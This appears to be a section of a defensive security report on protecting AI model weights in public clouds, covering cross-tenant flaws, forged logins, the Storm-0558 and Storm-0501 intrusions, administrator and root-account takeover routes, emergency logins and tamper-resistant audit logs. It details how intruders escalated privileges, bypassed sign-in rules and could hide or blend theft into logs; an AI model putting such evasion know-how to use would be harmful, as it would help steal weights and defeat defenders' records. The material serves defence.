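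Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes a second, wider failure, in which a database query broke out of its restricted environment and ran code on a gateway serving many customers. The gateway held a credential that led to a signing key, and anyone with that key could fetch the main key of any Cosmos DB account, in any region. The signing key also gave access to a directory of accounts, so an attacker could have looked up a particular company and then read and changed its databases.

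Customers who had closed their databases to the internet were exposed too, because the gateway also enforced network isolation. A private endpoint protects a service only while the provider's software works properly. Microsoft's login system, Entra ID, also stores data in Cosmos DB databases, and Wiz considered those databases potentially accessible.

Wiz reported the flaw on November 20, 2025, and Microsoft blocked the way in two days later. Removing the platform-wide key took until July 2026. Expert Insights' *Cosmos DB Flaw Put Every Database On The Service At Risk* (2026) noted that the flaw had no number in the public catalog, so a developer that tracks risks through that catalog would have missed it.

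A flaw in Apigee, Google Cloud's service for managing programming interfaces, came closer to exposing weights. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy*, an attacker could use Apigee's analytics system to read files in other customers' storage buckets, the kind of storage where developers keep weights. This is another confused deputy problem, but the deputy belonged to Google, so no external ID or trust policy set by the victim applied. A customer-managed encryption key might not have helped either, because Google's storage service normally decrypts files for any caller authorized to read them.

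Amiad reported another flaw in Apigee that allowed writing as well as reading. According to his company, Focal Security, the flaw didn't affect customers who themselves ran the part of Apigee that handles their data, because their version didn't use the shared data store. Those customers had to maintain that infrastructure, though, and Focal Security still recommends the managed version for smaller companies.

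Tenable also found two flaws in tools that researchers might use. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* (2026) describes how an attacker could use notebooks that run under a person's own identity to steal the credentials of any Google Cloud user, with little action by the victim. *Microsoft Azure Data Explorer Cross-Tenant Data Leak with Custom Dashboard* (2026) describes an attack through a dashboard that the attacker built in their own tenant and shared. Either attack might expose weights if the victim had standing access to them, so short-lived access and a separate weights account would limit the loss.

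### Forged logins

When someone logs in to a cloud, the provider issues a token, a short text identifying the caller, and signs it with a secret key. Services accept any token with a valid signature. Whoever holds the signing key can therefore create a token for any user the key covers, without a password or a second proof of identity.

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, reported that investigators link the group to the Chinese government.

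Several failures had to coincide. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. It still changed these keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It had no system to alert staff to the age of active keys. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but Microsoft had begun to list consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software meant to distinguish them. Business email therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

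Microsoft has never established how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key during its creation. In September 2023 it said the key had probably been taken from a file saved after a system crash, but it had found no such file containing the key. It corrected that statement six months later, after repeated questions from the Board.

The same group had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer from an acquired company, whose device the group had probably already compromised. Microsoft suspects that this breach is connected to the later intrusion but has produced no specific evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the later intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

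The attackers used the key to access email, but a stolen key that signed logins for storage or the control plane would give access to a weights bucket in the same way. Every policy on the bucket would treat the thief as an approved user.

A flaw in Entra ID, disclosed in September 2025, came closer to that. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), written by the researcher who found it, describes tokens that Microsoft's services use to act for users when they call one another. An older interface for managing Entra ID did not check which customer a token came from, so with a token from his own test tenant, the researcher could act as any user in any other tenant, including a global administrator.

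The finder needed only the victim's tenant identifier, which is public, and a user number, which an attacker could guess in minutes to hours because Microsoft issued the numbers in sequence. Global administrators can give themselves rights over every Azure subscription in their tenant, so separate subscriptions for research and weights would not have helped. A separate tenant for weights would not have helped either. The tokens also bypassed the customer's login rules, so no setting could have stopped the attack. The finder thought Microsoft's national clouds were probably out of reach from the public cloud, because they sign tokens with their own keys.

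He reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide by July 17. The flaw's entry in the public catalog, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives it the highest possible severity score, 10.

### Whether attackers used these flaws

Storm-0558 and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were real attacks. In the other cases, researchers found the flaw and the providers reported no sign that anyone else had used it, though the evidence for this varies in quality.

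Microsoft reviewed access logs for CosmosEscape and found no unauthorized activity beyond Wiz's tests. It also found no abuse of the Entra ID flaw in its internal records. Customers couldn't check the Entra ID finding themselves, because neither issuing the tokens nor reading data through the old interface was logged. Changes to a tenant did usually leave a trace, and the person who found the flaw published a search for those traces.

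Vulcan Cyber found no evidence at the time that attackers had used the 2024 NVIDIA flaw. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation of the 2025 flaw as "none", but CISA made that assessment only three days after NVIDIA published the fix. An attacker who escapes onto a host may also be able to delete the records kept there.

Storm-0558 shows how long a provider can fail to notice such an attack. The State Department, one of the victims, discovered it with a rule it had written for a log it paid extra for. Microsoft has no record of the key being stolen. Few such attacks are publicly known, but this could be because they are rare or because they are poorly detected, and a developer protecting something worth billions of dollars shouldn't assume they are rare.

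### What a renter can do

**Single-tenant machines.** A provider can reserve a physical server for one customer, either as a dedicated host for its virtual machines or as bare metal, where the customer installs its own operating system. This prevents other customers on the same server from breaking out of a container or reading data through a shared processor. Training runs gain less from this than small evaluation and data processing jobs, because the largest GPU machines usually take up a whole server anyway.

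Nanos and colleagues report that frontier labs take bare-metal clusters and generally give the operator only read-only access to their systems. Reserving servers for one customer does not protect against a forged login, and those servers may still share a network, storage and management system with other customers. The open management networks in the 2026 tests were faults in these shared systems. On bare metal, a previous customer's tampering with the firmware, the software built into the hardware, could also persist unless the provider checks or reinstalls the firmware between customers.

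**Customer-held keys.** The phrase covers three arrangements that protect against different failures.

On AWS, a customer-managed key in the provider's key service adds a second check, as in the six-account layout, but anyone who can forge an administrator's login can pass both.

AWS and Google Cloud can also use a key that the developer keeps outside the cloud. The developer can then cut off access even if the provider's key service fails, and can see each request for the key. The provider still handles the decrypted file, and an outage at the outside key store would stop training jobs from loading data.

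In client-side encryption, the developer's program encrypts a checkpoint before saving it, so the provider stores only the encrypted version. InfoQ (2021) quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who saw the first Cosmos DB flaw as a reason to encrypt data this way. If the files had been encrypted like this, an attacker using the Apigee flaw or a forged storage login would have obtained files they couldn't read.

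Encryption of this kind suits weights, because a job loads the whole file, but it is awkward for a database, which has to search its contents. One processor core that decrypts two gigabytes a second would need about 17 minutes for a two-terabyte model, and a cluster can split the work over thousands of cores. Storing the key safely is harder. If jobs fetch it from a service that accepts the provider's logins, an attacker who can forge those logins can fetch it too, so the developer needs a key service that verifies jobs in its own way.

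**Confidential computing.** Client-side encryption stops protecting the weights once a job decrypts them into memory. Confidential computing protects them there by encrypting the virtual machine's memory or blocking access to it, so that the host's administrator can't read it. The chips also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which hardware and software are running. The developer's key service can check the attestation and release the weights key only to a machine running approved software. A forged login alone then can't obtain the key, provided the key service is outside the provider's control.

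NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its H100 chip. Several limits matter for training:

- Data passing between the processor and the GPU has to be encrypted, which slows jobs that move a lot of it.
- The H100 generation doesn't encrypt the fast links between GPUs in one server. NVIDIA added that protection in the next generation, Blackwell.
- Traffic between servers needs separate encryption, so protecting one machine doesn't protect a run spread over thousands.
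- Researchers have extracted attestation keys from current server processors by fitting a device to the memory connection. The provider's staff have the physical access this requires.

Confidential computing also doesn't restrict what the approved program does. A compromised training job can still leak the weights, and an attacker with a researcher's stolen login can still steal them if the job accepts her code. For now, confidential computing is easier to justify for serving a finished model from a few machines at a less trusted provider than for a large training run.

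| Reply | Another customer escapes onto the host | A shared service answers the wrong customer | Forged logins or compromised provider staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-tenant machines | Stops it on the developer's servers | No effect | No effect |
| Customer-managed key in the provider's key service | No effect on weights in memory | Stops some cases on AWS, few on Google Cloud or Azure | Little effect |
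| Client-side encryption with a separate key service | Protects stored weights but not those in memory | Stops anyone reading the stored weights | Protects stored weights if the key service doesn't trust the provider's logins |
| Confidential computing on GPUs | Protects weights in memory, within the limits above | No effect on stored files by itself | Stops remote access to memory but not a skilled physical attack |
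| Contract terms | No technical effect | No technical effect | No technical effect |

A developer's contract with its cloud provider can determine how soon the developer hears of a problem and what it can check. The Cyber Safety Review Board has said that cloud providers don't always publish flaws they can fix without action by customers, and recommended that they disclose more, even where no regulation requires it. The public account of CosmosEscape came eight months after Microsoft's emergency fix. A developer could ask to be told within days about any flaw that let one customer reach another, even if the provider found no abuse, so that it can replace its keys and examine its own records.

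Other useful terms are deadlines for security patches, access to the provider's logs of staff activity and permission to test isolation between two of the developer's own accounts. For GPU specialists, another useful term is membership of NVIDIA's early-warning program, which Nanos and colleagues recommend to all of them. They sometimes had to tell a provider's customers and investors about a flaw before the provider acted. A large AI developer may be a specialist's biggest customer and can insist on such terms before it signs. It has less leverage over Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and a small laboratory will probably have to accept the standard contract from any of them.

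## Who controls the cloud organization: management accounts, root users and emergency logins

An attacker who takes over a real login with enough authority doesn't need to forge one. The boundaries described so far are all settings that a few identities at the top of the cloud organization can change. An administrator in the AWS management account, which service control policies (SCPs) don't restrict, can detach the guardrails on the weights account, move it to a part of the organization where they don't apply, or enter it through its ready-made administrator role. Keeping the weights in a separate organization puts them out of this administrator's reach, but that organization has top administrators too.

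### AWS: root users and delegated administrators

A developer that wants to keep the organization's administrators out of the weights account might delete the default administrator role there. The administrators could still get in through the account's root user, which signs in with an email address and a password.

According to AWS, authorized roles in the management account can change a member account's root email address and contact details. If the customer has turned on central root management, these roles can also delete the root user's credentials and allow password recovery. An intruder with such a role could delete the existing password and multi-factor authentication (MFA) device, change the root email address to their own and set a new password. AWS gives root users 35 days from their first sign-in attempt to register an MFA device, so the intruder could then register their own.

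A separate keys account doesn't fully solve this, because AWS Support can restore control of a key that nobody can manage. Support confirms the request through the root user's primary phone number, which the management account can change. The central tools can also remove a bucket policy that denies access to everyone. Sealing an old model with such a policy therefore protects it from the weights account's administrators but not from the organization's.

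AWS also lets a company move some of the management account's work to a member account, which becomes a delegated administrator for a particular service. AWS's *Best practices for the management account* recommends this so that fewer people need access to the management account. But a delegated administrator for IAM, Amazon's identity service, can allow root password recovery in other accounts, and one for account management can change their root email addresses. If a company gives both jobs to its security tools account, an intruder there can take over the weights account's root user without entering the management account.

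A delegated administrator for StackSets could use templates to create an administrator role in many accounts at once. Delegated administrators are member accounts, so SCPs apply to them, and the developer can use an SCP to limit these functions to a few roles.

Member accounts can also close themselves or leave the organization. Since July 10, 2026, organizations created in the AWS web console have come with an SCP that forbids both. Customers who created their organization earlier, or who create one with code or command-line tools, have to add the SCP themselves.

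### Google Cloud: super administrators and organization administrators

Google keeps a customer's users and groups in a directory, either Cloud Identity or Google Workspace, separate from the tree of projects and resources. Super administrators control the directory, while Organization Administrators control the tree and can grant roles anywhere in it, including on the weights project.

According to Google's *Super administrator account best practices*, a super administrator can choose who becomes an Organization Administrator. Google recommends giving the two roles to different people and using Organization Administrators for daily work. People then use the more powerful super administrator login less often, but an intruder who takes it over can still make themselves an Organization Administrator.

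A super administrator can also give someone access to the weights by adding that person to a group that already has it. A company can forbid its staff to add outsiders to groups, but Google's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* notes that this rule doesn't apply to super administrators. Google suggests an alert whenever someone modifies an allow policy, but that alert wouldn't detect a new group member, because adding one doesn't change the policy. The developer should therefore also monitor the membership of every group that can read weights, or grant that access only to individual identities.

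Google Cloud customers need one Cloud Identity or Workspace account for each organization, so a separate organization for model weights has its own super administrators.

### Azure: global administrators

Azure has a similar division. Entra ID holds the users, and its most powerful role, Global Administrator, doesn't by itself give access to Azure subscriptions. Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* explains that a Global Administrator can change one setting to become User Access Administrator at the top of the resource hierarchy. They can then assign any role in any subscription.

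ADSecurity's *Entra & Azure Elevated Access Revisited* describes the option as an intentional way for customers to regain control of subscriptions after losing access. Many companies let administrators activate the Global Administrator role only for a limited period. If an intruder elevates their access during that period, they keep the right to assign roles in every subscription after the role expires, until somebody removes that right. Microsoft advises administrators to switch the setting off before they give up the role, but an intruder has no reason to do so.

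### How Storm-0501 took over a company's Azure subscriptions

Microsoft's *Storm-0501’s evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes an attack in which gaining the Global Administrator role was the decisive step. Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that extorts money from organizations. The victim was a large enterprise whose subsidiaries ran separate Azure tenants. Each subsidiary had its own office login system (Active Directory), and these systems were linked by trust relationships.

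Microsoft's description of the attack begins with the intruders already in control of one of the office login systems. They had taken over a server that copies staff logins from the office system to Entra ID, and used the server's identity to list the users and resources in the first tenant. They then tried to sign in as several of the tenant's administrators. They apparently had the right passwords, but every attempt failed because the tenant also required a second proof of identity and applied other sign-in rules.

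The intruders used the trust between the office systems to reach another subsidiary, where they took over a second copying server. In that tenant they found a Global Administrator account that belonged to a program and had no second proof of identity. The account originated in the office system, so they reset its password there, and the server copied the new password to Entra ID. When they signed in, Entra ID let them register their own second proof of identity. The last obstacle was a rule that accepted the login only from machines registered in both systems, so they moved from machine to machine until they found a server that qualified.

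As Global Administrators, the intruders first registered their own tenant as a trusted source of logins, which let them sign in as almost any user. They then elevated their access, made themselves Owner of every subscription they could find, opened storage accounts to the internet and copied out the data. Finally, they deleted storage accounts, disk snapshots and backups. Locks and retention rules blocked some deletions, but the intruders removed many of these protections.

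The attackers encrypted some of the remaining data with a new key and deleted the key, but Azure lets customers recover a deleted key for 90 days by default. They then used an employee's compromised account to demand a ransom over Microsoft Teams. Microsoft doesn't say whether the victim paid.

Separate subscriptions gave no protection in this attack. Separate tenants helped a little, because the first tenant's login rules worked, but the intruders used the connected office systems to reach a tenant with a weaker account. An AI developer that keeps its weights in a separate tenant but copies administrators' logins there from its office system takes the same risk. The locks and retention rules saved some files from deletion but would not have stopped anyone from copying model weights.

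Microsoft recommends that Global Administrator accounts exist only in the cloud, with no tie to the office system, and that every privileged user register a second proof of identity in advance. Either measure would have blocked the method these intruders used to take over the account. Microsoft has also reduced the permissions of the identity that copies logins to Entra ID.

### Protections and the attacks they stop

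| Protection | Attack it stops | Attack that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Empty management account | Hostile code or a stolen machine role inside the account that guardrails don't restrict | Theft of an organization administrator's login |
| No root credentials in member accounts | Theft or reset of a member account's root password | An organization administrator who restores the credentials |
| Hardware sign-in keys | Fake login pages and stolen passwords | Malware that takes over a session after the owner signs in |
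| Time-limited elevation | Misuse of a stolen login while its powers are inactive | An intruder who can activate the powers alone |
| Approval by a second person | A single dishonest or compromised administrator | Two administrators working together, or a careless approver |

The developer should keep the management account empty. AWS advises customers to create the organization from a new account. An old account may contain forgotten machines, roles and vendor connections, and SCPs don't apply to anything in the management account. The developer should treat a build pipeline that can deploy to the management account as if it ran there.

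**Central removal of root credentials.** Since November 2024, AWS has let customers remove root credentials from member accounts centrally (AWS, 2024). New accounts created through an organization have no root credentials by default. For a few tasks that only the root user can perform, a central administrator opens a root session in the member account, which AWS limits to 15 minutes and one kind of task. An SCP that denies everything to root users also blocks these sessions, so the developer has to write an exception for them.

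The management account still has a root user. AWS suggests that one group of administrators hold its password and another hold its multi-factor authentication device, so that signing in takes a person from each group.

A hardware security key is a small device that signs a challenge from the login page. The signature is valid only for the genuine site's address, so an attacker who lures an administrator to a fake page gets nothing they can reuse on the real one. AWS recommends these keys, and so does Google's *Security best practices for administrator accounts*. The developer should register them when it creates each account, because the Storm-0501 intruders succeeded by registering first.

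**Time-limited elevation.** Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management lets an eligible administrator activate a role for a limited time when needed, instead of holding it permanently. This gives less protection if an intruder controls the administrator's laptop and can request activation, so it works best when a second person must approve the request. Google recommends short sign-in periods for super administrators, a weaker measure that mainly limits how long an intruder can use a stolen session.

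**Requiring a second person's approval** is the main defense against an insider, but it can also lock everyone out. Microsoft describes a tenant in which every Global Administrator is eligible for the role but not active in it, activation needs approval, and nobody has chosen the approvers. The default approvers are active administrators, but there are none, so nobody can activate the role.

### The emergency login

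An emergency login, often called a break-glass identity, lets administrators back in when normal logins fail, for example because the company's login system is down or a phone network outage stops sign-in codes from arriving. The failure may also come from the rules that protect other administrator logins, so the emergency login must be exempt from many of them. It therefore always has full authority and faces fewer checks than any other administrator login.

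Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts that exist only in the cloud and don't depend on the company's own login system. They should hold the Global Administrator role permanently and be exempt from any sign-in rule that could block them. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* also recommends exempting at least one of them from a second proof of identity, but Microsoft now requires emergency accounts to have one. The requirement is safer, and a hardware key meets it without needing a phone network or the company's login system.

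Microsoft's emergency access guidance recommends storing the keys to emergency accounts in fireproof safes at separate locations, and its implementation guide allows access only when more than one person authorizes it. The developer could also give each key's PIN to people who can't open the safe, so that neither a burglar nor a single administrator could use the key. Emergency credentials should not expire, and cleanup programs should not delete emergency accounts for inactivity. AWS warns against keeping a root password in a tool that runs in the account it opens. The same applies to a password manager that staff reach through the company login, because it would be unavailable if that login failed.

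Staff who take the emergency login from the safe should sign in from a machine reserved for that purpose, since malware on an ordinary laptop could take over the session. They should use the emergency login only to repair normal sign-in, then do any other work with their own logins, which record who did what. Afterwards, people who weren't involved should check whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and compare the actions taken with the reason given.

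Every sign-in to an emergency account should trigger an alert, because legitimate uses are rare. Microsoft's example gives the alert the highest severity and sends it by email, text message, push notification or phone call. At least one alert should go to people who can't open the safe holding the credentials, over a channel that works without the company login.

The alarm may still come too late to stop an intruder from copying the weights. Microsoft lets the customer choose how often the check runs. A two-terabyte model takes less than three minutes to copy at 100 gigabits per second, so a check every five minutes might report the sign-in after the copy has finished. The intruder must first grant themselves access, but a script can do that quickly. Client-side encryption would limit the loss if the keys were outside the tenant and beyond the emergency login's control.

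Microsoft recommends testing emergency logins at least every 90 days and after staff changes. In each test, staff should sign in, perform an administrative task and confirm that the alarm goes off. They should also review who may use the login and change the safe's combination when someone with access leaves.

A test of an emergency login should confirm that it can re-enable accounts and reset passwords, as well as sign in. CIAOPS's *My kingdom for a global admin login* (2024) recommends this after a lockout in which the emergency account lacked the permissions to restore the administrators and Microsoft had to step in.

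### Recovery through the provider's support staff

Providers also help customers who have lost every login, and an attacker can seek the same help by persuading the provider that they are the customer. In the CIAOPS case, Microsoft's Data Protection team ended the lockout by resetting the password of an existing Global Administrator. This shows that someone outside the customer's company can restore access to that company's most powerful role.

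AWS partly automates recovery for a root user who has lost the sign-in device. According to AWS's *Recover an MFA protected identity in IAM*, the user can enter the password, confirm an email and answer a call to the registered phone number. Anyone who can read the root user's email can also reset the password, so an attacker who controls both the mailbox and the phone number can sign in without the hardware key, however securely the developer stores it.

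AWS advises giving the root user's mailbox and phone to different groups. A customer can also ask AWS Support to switch off sign-in by email and phone. Doing so seems worth the risk of a slower recovery for the management account's root user, provided the developer has registered several hardware keys (AWS allows up to eight).

If the root user's email and phone don't work, AWS Support staff decide whether to restore access. A customer whose phone was stolen described the process on AWS's support forum in *Locked out of root account (lost MFA + stolen phone)*. AWS asked for a notarized affidavit and a copy of the customer's identity card, then waited 24 hours before removing the sign-in device from the account. The process took several days. This is one person's report, and AWS may check a large company differently. Forged papers might pass such a check, but the waiting period gives the real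 owner a chance to object if they learn of the request.

Google relies heavily on proof that the customer controls its domain. Google's *Recovering administrator access to your account* explains that an administrator without a recovery phone or email can prove this by adding a record to the domain's DNS settings. Even an ordinary user with such proof can become a super administrator if the existing administrators are inactive and don't respond when Google contacts them.

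An intruder with one employee's login and control of the company's DNS could try this route. The safeguard depends on an administrator replying, so a developer whose super administrators rarely sign in should have someone read those administrators' email every day.

Microsoft's checks also include DNS. Amjad P (2025), in *Locked out of Microsoft 365 tenant*, reported completing every check Microsoft requested but remaining locked out for nearly a week. On AWS, whoever owns the domain of the root user's email address can restore that address if it is lost, and then reset the root user's password (AWS, *Troubleshoot issues with the root user*).

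The developer's login at its domain registrar needs the same protection as the management account, including hardware keys and approval by a second person, because it can help someone take over the cloud organization. The login often belongs to the team that runs the public website, who may not know about this risk. The developer can also use a separate domain, with no website or staff email, for its root users' email addresses. Before signing a large contract, it could ask the cloud provider to accept recovery requests only from named people and to confirm each request with a second named person.

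## Audit logs that an intruder cannot alter

If an intruder takes over an administrator's login, the developer finds out mainly from the audit log, the provider's record of requests to its control plane. Each entry gives the caller, the time, the action and usually the network address the request came from. The intruder may be able to use the stolen login to switch off or erase the log, so the developer has to keep the record somewhere that login can't reach.

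### Configuration changes and reads of files

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, sorts most requests into two kinds. Management events cover changes to the setup, such as a new role or an edited bucket policy. Data events cover work on the contents, such as reading one file from a bucket. *WKLD.07*, an item in AWS's security advice, warns that management events don't capture reads or writes of individual files.

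CloudTrail records management events automatically, and customers can search the last 90 days of them for free. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that customers must turn on data events themselves and pay extra for them. With the default settings, a developer could see in the logs that somebody had opened the weights bucket to an outside account, but not that the outsider had downloaded the model.

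Data events are a separate setting for ordinary buckets, Amazon's faster "directory" buckets and disk snapshots. If the developer turns them on only for ordinary buckets, a thief could read a checkpoint from a snapshot block by block, without attaching the snapshot to a machine, and leave no record.

The key service's logs are a partial substitute. AWS counts decryption requests as management events, which are logged by default, so a developer that encrypts its weights with its own key gets some record of each reader. However, AWS's *Creating a trail for your organization in the console* describes a setting that excludes these events, and many customers have a reason to choose it, because encryption and decryption make up more than 99 percent of the key service's events. The storage service can also reuse a key for many files to reduce key requests, and one decryption record may then cover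 thousands of reads.

### One trail, a separate account and locked storage

A trail makes CloudTrail deliver its records to a bucket, and the developer can create one trail for the whole organization. According to AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization*, member accounts can see this trail but can't stop it or change what it records, and accounts that join later are included automatically. A compromised administrator of the research account therefore can't switch off the central record of their actions.

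The trail can still have gaps. If its home region is opt-in, it receives nothing from accounts that haven't opted in to that region. When an account leaves the organization, the trail stops covering it, though its older records stay in the bucket.

AWS's *Security OU* recommends managing the organization trail from a security tools account and storing its files in a bucket in a separate log account. Someone who takes over the security tools account can stop future records but can't delete past ones. AWS's checklist for the bucket also recommends accepting uploads only from that trail and using a customer-managed encryption key. Analysts can query the records from the security tools account, so they never need to sign in to the log account.

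An intruder who takes over the log account could still delete the files. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes write-once storage that prevents this for a fixed period. In its governance mode, anyone with a special permission can override the lock, and Amazon's web console sends the override automatically when such a person clicks delete. In its compliance mode, nobody, including the account's root user, can delete a locked file or shorten the period. Audit logs need compliance mode, since an intruder may well hold the special permission.

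The only way around compliance mode is to delete the whole AWS account. An administrator in the management account can close the log account, although AWS normally allows 90 days to reopen it. To guard against this, a developer can send a second copy of the records to an account in a different organization. The second copy costs $2.00 per 100,000 management events, so a weights account that produces a million events a month would add $20 a month.

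The lock protects each version of a file, but it doesn't stop an intruder from hiding one. An ordinary delete request places a marker over the file, and an intruder with permission to upload can add a false version under the same name. The original survives, but an investigator who lists the bucket in the usual way won't see it.

### A chain of signed digests

CloudTrail can also produce digest files, which let the developer check whether anyone has changed the records. Every hour, CloudTrail writes a digest that lists the log files it delivered and the hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different hash. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest also contains the hash and signature of the previous one. AWS signs each digest with a private key that customers don't hold.

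Suppose CloudTrail delivers one log file an hour for three hours. Writing H for a hash and S for AWS's signature:

```
Digest 1 contains: H(log 1)
Digest 2 contains: H(log 2), H(digest 1), S(digest 1)
Digest 3 contains: H(log 3), H(digest 2), S(digest 2)
```

An intruder edits the weights bucket's policy during the second hour, so the evidence is in log 2. The table shows what happens if the intruder tries to remove that evidence and the developer then runs AWS's checking command, `validate-logs`, which starts with the newest digest and works backward.

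| What the intruder does | What the check reports |
|---|---|
| Edits log 2 | The hash of log 2 doesn't match the one in digest 2 |
| Deletes log 2 | Log 2 not found |
| Edits log 2 and puts the new hash in digest 2 | The signature on digest 2 is invalid |
| Deletes log 2 and digest 2 | Digest 2 not found, because digest 3 still refers to it |
| Deletes logs 2 and 3 and digests 2 and 3 | Nothing at first, but digest 2 and digest 3 are missing once digest 4 arrives |

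The last row shows that the chain is weakest at its newest end. The intruder could stop the trail before digest 4 arrives. CloudTrail then delivers a final digest that can include the request to stop, and the intruder would have to delete that too. After that, no later digest refers to the missing ones, so the chain appears to end early. If the intruder restarts the trail, the first new digest has empty fields where the reference to the previous digest should be. The developer should therefore treat any unplanned fresh start as an incident and raise an alarm when the newest digest is more than about an hour old.

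If an intruder writes a false log over a real one, the digest check reports a mismatch, and the lock keeps the original readable.

AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* notes that turning on log file validation only makes CloudTrail deliver digests. Somebody still has to run the check. The command works on one region at a time and, for an organization trail, one account at a time, so six accounts in ten regions need 60 runs. It also requires the files to be where CloudTrail put them, so the developer needs its own program to check a copy in another organization. The administrators whose actions are logged should not be able to control the machine that runs the checks, or one of them could make it falsely report that the logs are intact.

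### What valid digests don't prove

A valid digest chain proves that nobody has changed the log files since CloudTrail delivered them, but it doesn't cover events that CloudTrail never recorded. If data events are off, a thief can download the weights and every digest will still be valid. CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour with no log files, which helps to distinguish such an hour from one whose digest somebody deleted. But an empty digest means only that CloudTrail delivered no log files, and a trail that records few kinds of event can deliver none during heavy activity.

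Some attacks also happen where the provider keeps no customer log, as with reads through the 2025 Entra ID flaw.

Accurate entries can still be misleading. CloudTrail attributes a request to the role whose credentials signed it, so a thief using the training role's credentials appears as the training role. The chain also depends on AWS, which holds the signing keys and writes the records, so somebody who controlled that part of Amazon's systems could sign a false history.

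### Google Cloud and Azure

All three large clouds keep a log of configuration changes that customers can't turn off, but leave it to customers to set up logging for most reads of stored data.

| Log | What it records | On by default? | Can the customer's administrators turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS event history | Management events, for 90 days | Yes | No |
| AWS data events | Reads and writes of contents | No | Yes |
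| Google Cloud Admin Activity | Configuration changes by users | Yes | No |
| Google Cloud System Event | Configuration changes by Google's own systems | Yes | No |
| Google Cloud Policy Denied | Requests that a security policy refused | Yes | No, but they can stop Google from storing it |
| Google Cloud Data Access | Reads of settings, and reads and writes of contents | Only for BigQuery, a database service | Yes |
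| Azure activity log | Configuration changes, for 90 days | Yes | No |
| Azure resource logs | Reads and writes of contents | No | Yes |

Logs that can't be turned off matter because they record an intruder turning off the others, and the intruder can't erase that record. AWS's event history, for example, still shows who stopped a trail. But investigators have to search it separately for each account and region, and it keeps events for only 90 days.

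Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* states that resources anyone can open don't produce audit logs, even with Data Access logs turned on. An intruder who makes a weights bucket public could therefore download the model without the reads being logged. The change to the bucket's permissions would appear in the Admin Activity log, so the developer should have an alarm for that change. The developer should also have an organization policy that forbids public buckets.

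Google's logs also replace a caller's address with the label "gce-internal-ip" when a machine in another customer's organization reads a file without using a public address. If only the developer's own machines should read a weights bucket, that label is a good reason to raise an alarm.

Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* states that customers can't change or delete entries in the activity log, but that the log doesn't usually capture reads. To record reads, the developer needs a diagnostic setting for each resource, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings and resource logs*. A storage account that somebody creates for an urgent experiment will therefore have no read log unless an Azure Policy rule adds the setting automatically.

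Developers on Azure or Google Cloud can copy their logs to write-once storage in a separate subscription or project, as on AWS. Azure's time-based retention rules protect the files only once an administrator has locked them, because an unlocked rule can still be deleted. The Storm-0501 intruders deleted many such protections. Google's equivalent also needs a separate locking step, which cannot be reversed.

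### The cost of recording every read

Programs usually read a large file in parts. If a training job reads a 10-terabyte checkpoint in parts of 64 megabytes, each part is a separate request and a separate data event:

10 TB ÷ 64 MB ≈ 156,000 events

If each of 1,000 machines reads the whole checkpoint:

156,000 × 1,000 = 156 million events

AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events delivered to a bucket, so recording the first case costs about 16 cents and the second about $156. Training software often has each machine read only its own share, which brings the cost back toward 16 cents. Even $156 is small compared with the cost of the machines. If each of the 1,000 has eight GPUs that rent for $2 an hour each, the cluster costs $16,000 an hour, so $156 would rent it for about 35 seconds.

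Analysis adds to the bill but doesn't change its scale. AWS sells five-minute summaries of data events and a service that detects unusual activity. Each costs $0.03 per 100,000 events, or about $47 for the large load. If an average record takes 1.5 kilobytes, sending all 156 million to Amazon's live log service would add around $165.

Logging access to the training data can cost more than logging access to the weights. A run that reads 10 billion small files would generate $10,000 in logging charges, and most of the events would be useless to an investigator. The developer can filter the trail to record every request to the weights buckets but only writes to the datasets, because a write could be an attempt to poison the data.

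### Why a theft can look like a normal load

A thief who reads the same checkpoint once adds 156,000 events to the 156 million, an increase of 0.1 percent. One crash and restart adds a thousand times as many, so an alarm triggered by a jump in reads will mostly detect crashed training runs. The thief's entries also show the same role, bucket, file names and request type as the job's own.

Counting requests can also miss a copy between buckets. The storage service copies up to five gigabytes per request, so moving ten terabytes takes only about 2,000 requests, far fewer than a single machine makes in a normal load. Few legitimate jobs copy weights this way, so an alarm on every copy out of the weights bucket would probably go off rarely enough for someone to read each alert.

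The other fields of each entry contain more useful signs. The developer can have each job take on its role under a session name that contains the job's number, then compare the log with the scheduler's list. A read is worth investigating if it has no matching job, happens after the job has ended, or is a second full read by a machine that hasn't restarted. A read through an unfamiliar network endpoint is also worth investigating, although the data perimeter should have blocked it.

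None of these rules detects malicious code inside a legitimate job. The job loads the checkpoint as usual, the code copies the weights from memory, and the storage log contains the same entries as it would without the theft. To detect this theft, the developer has to monitor what leaves the training network.

### How logging fails

| Failure | Guardrail | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody stops or deletes the trail | Let only a deployment role change it, and keep a second trail elsewhere | Any request to stop the trail, or a missing hourly digest |
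| Somebody narrows the filters | Reserve changes to the filters for the same role | Any difference between the trail's settings and an approved copy |
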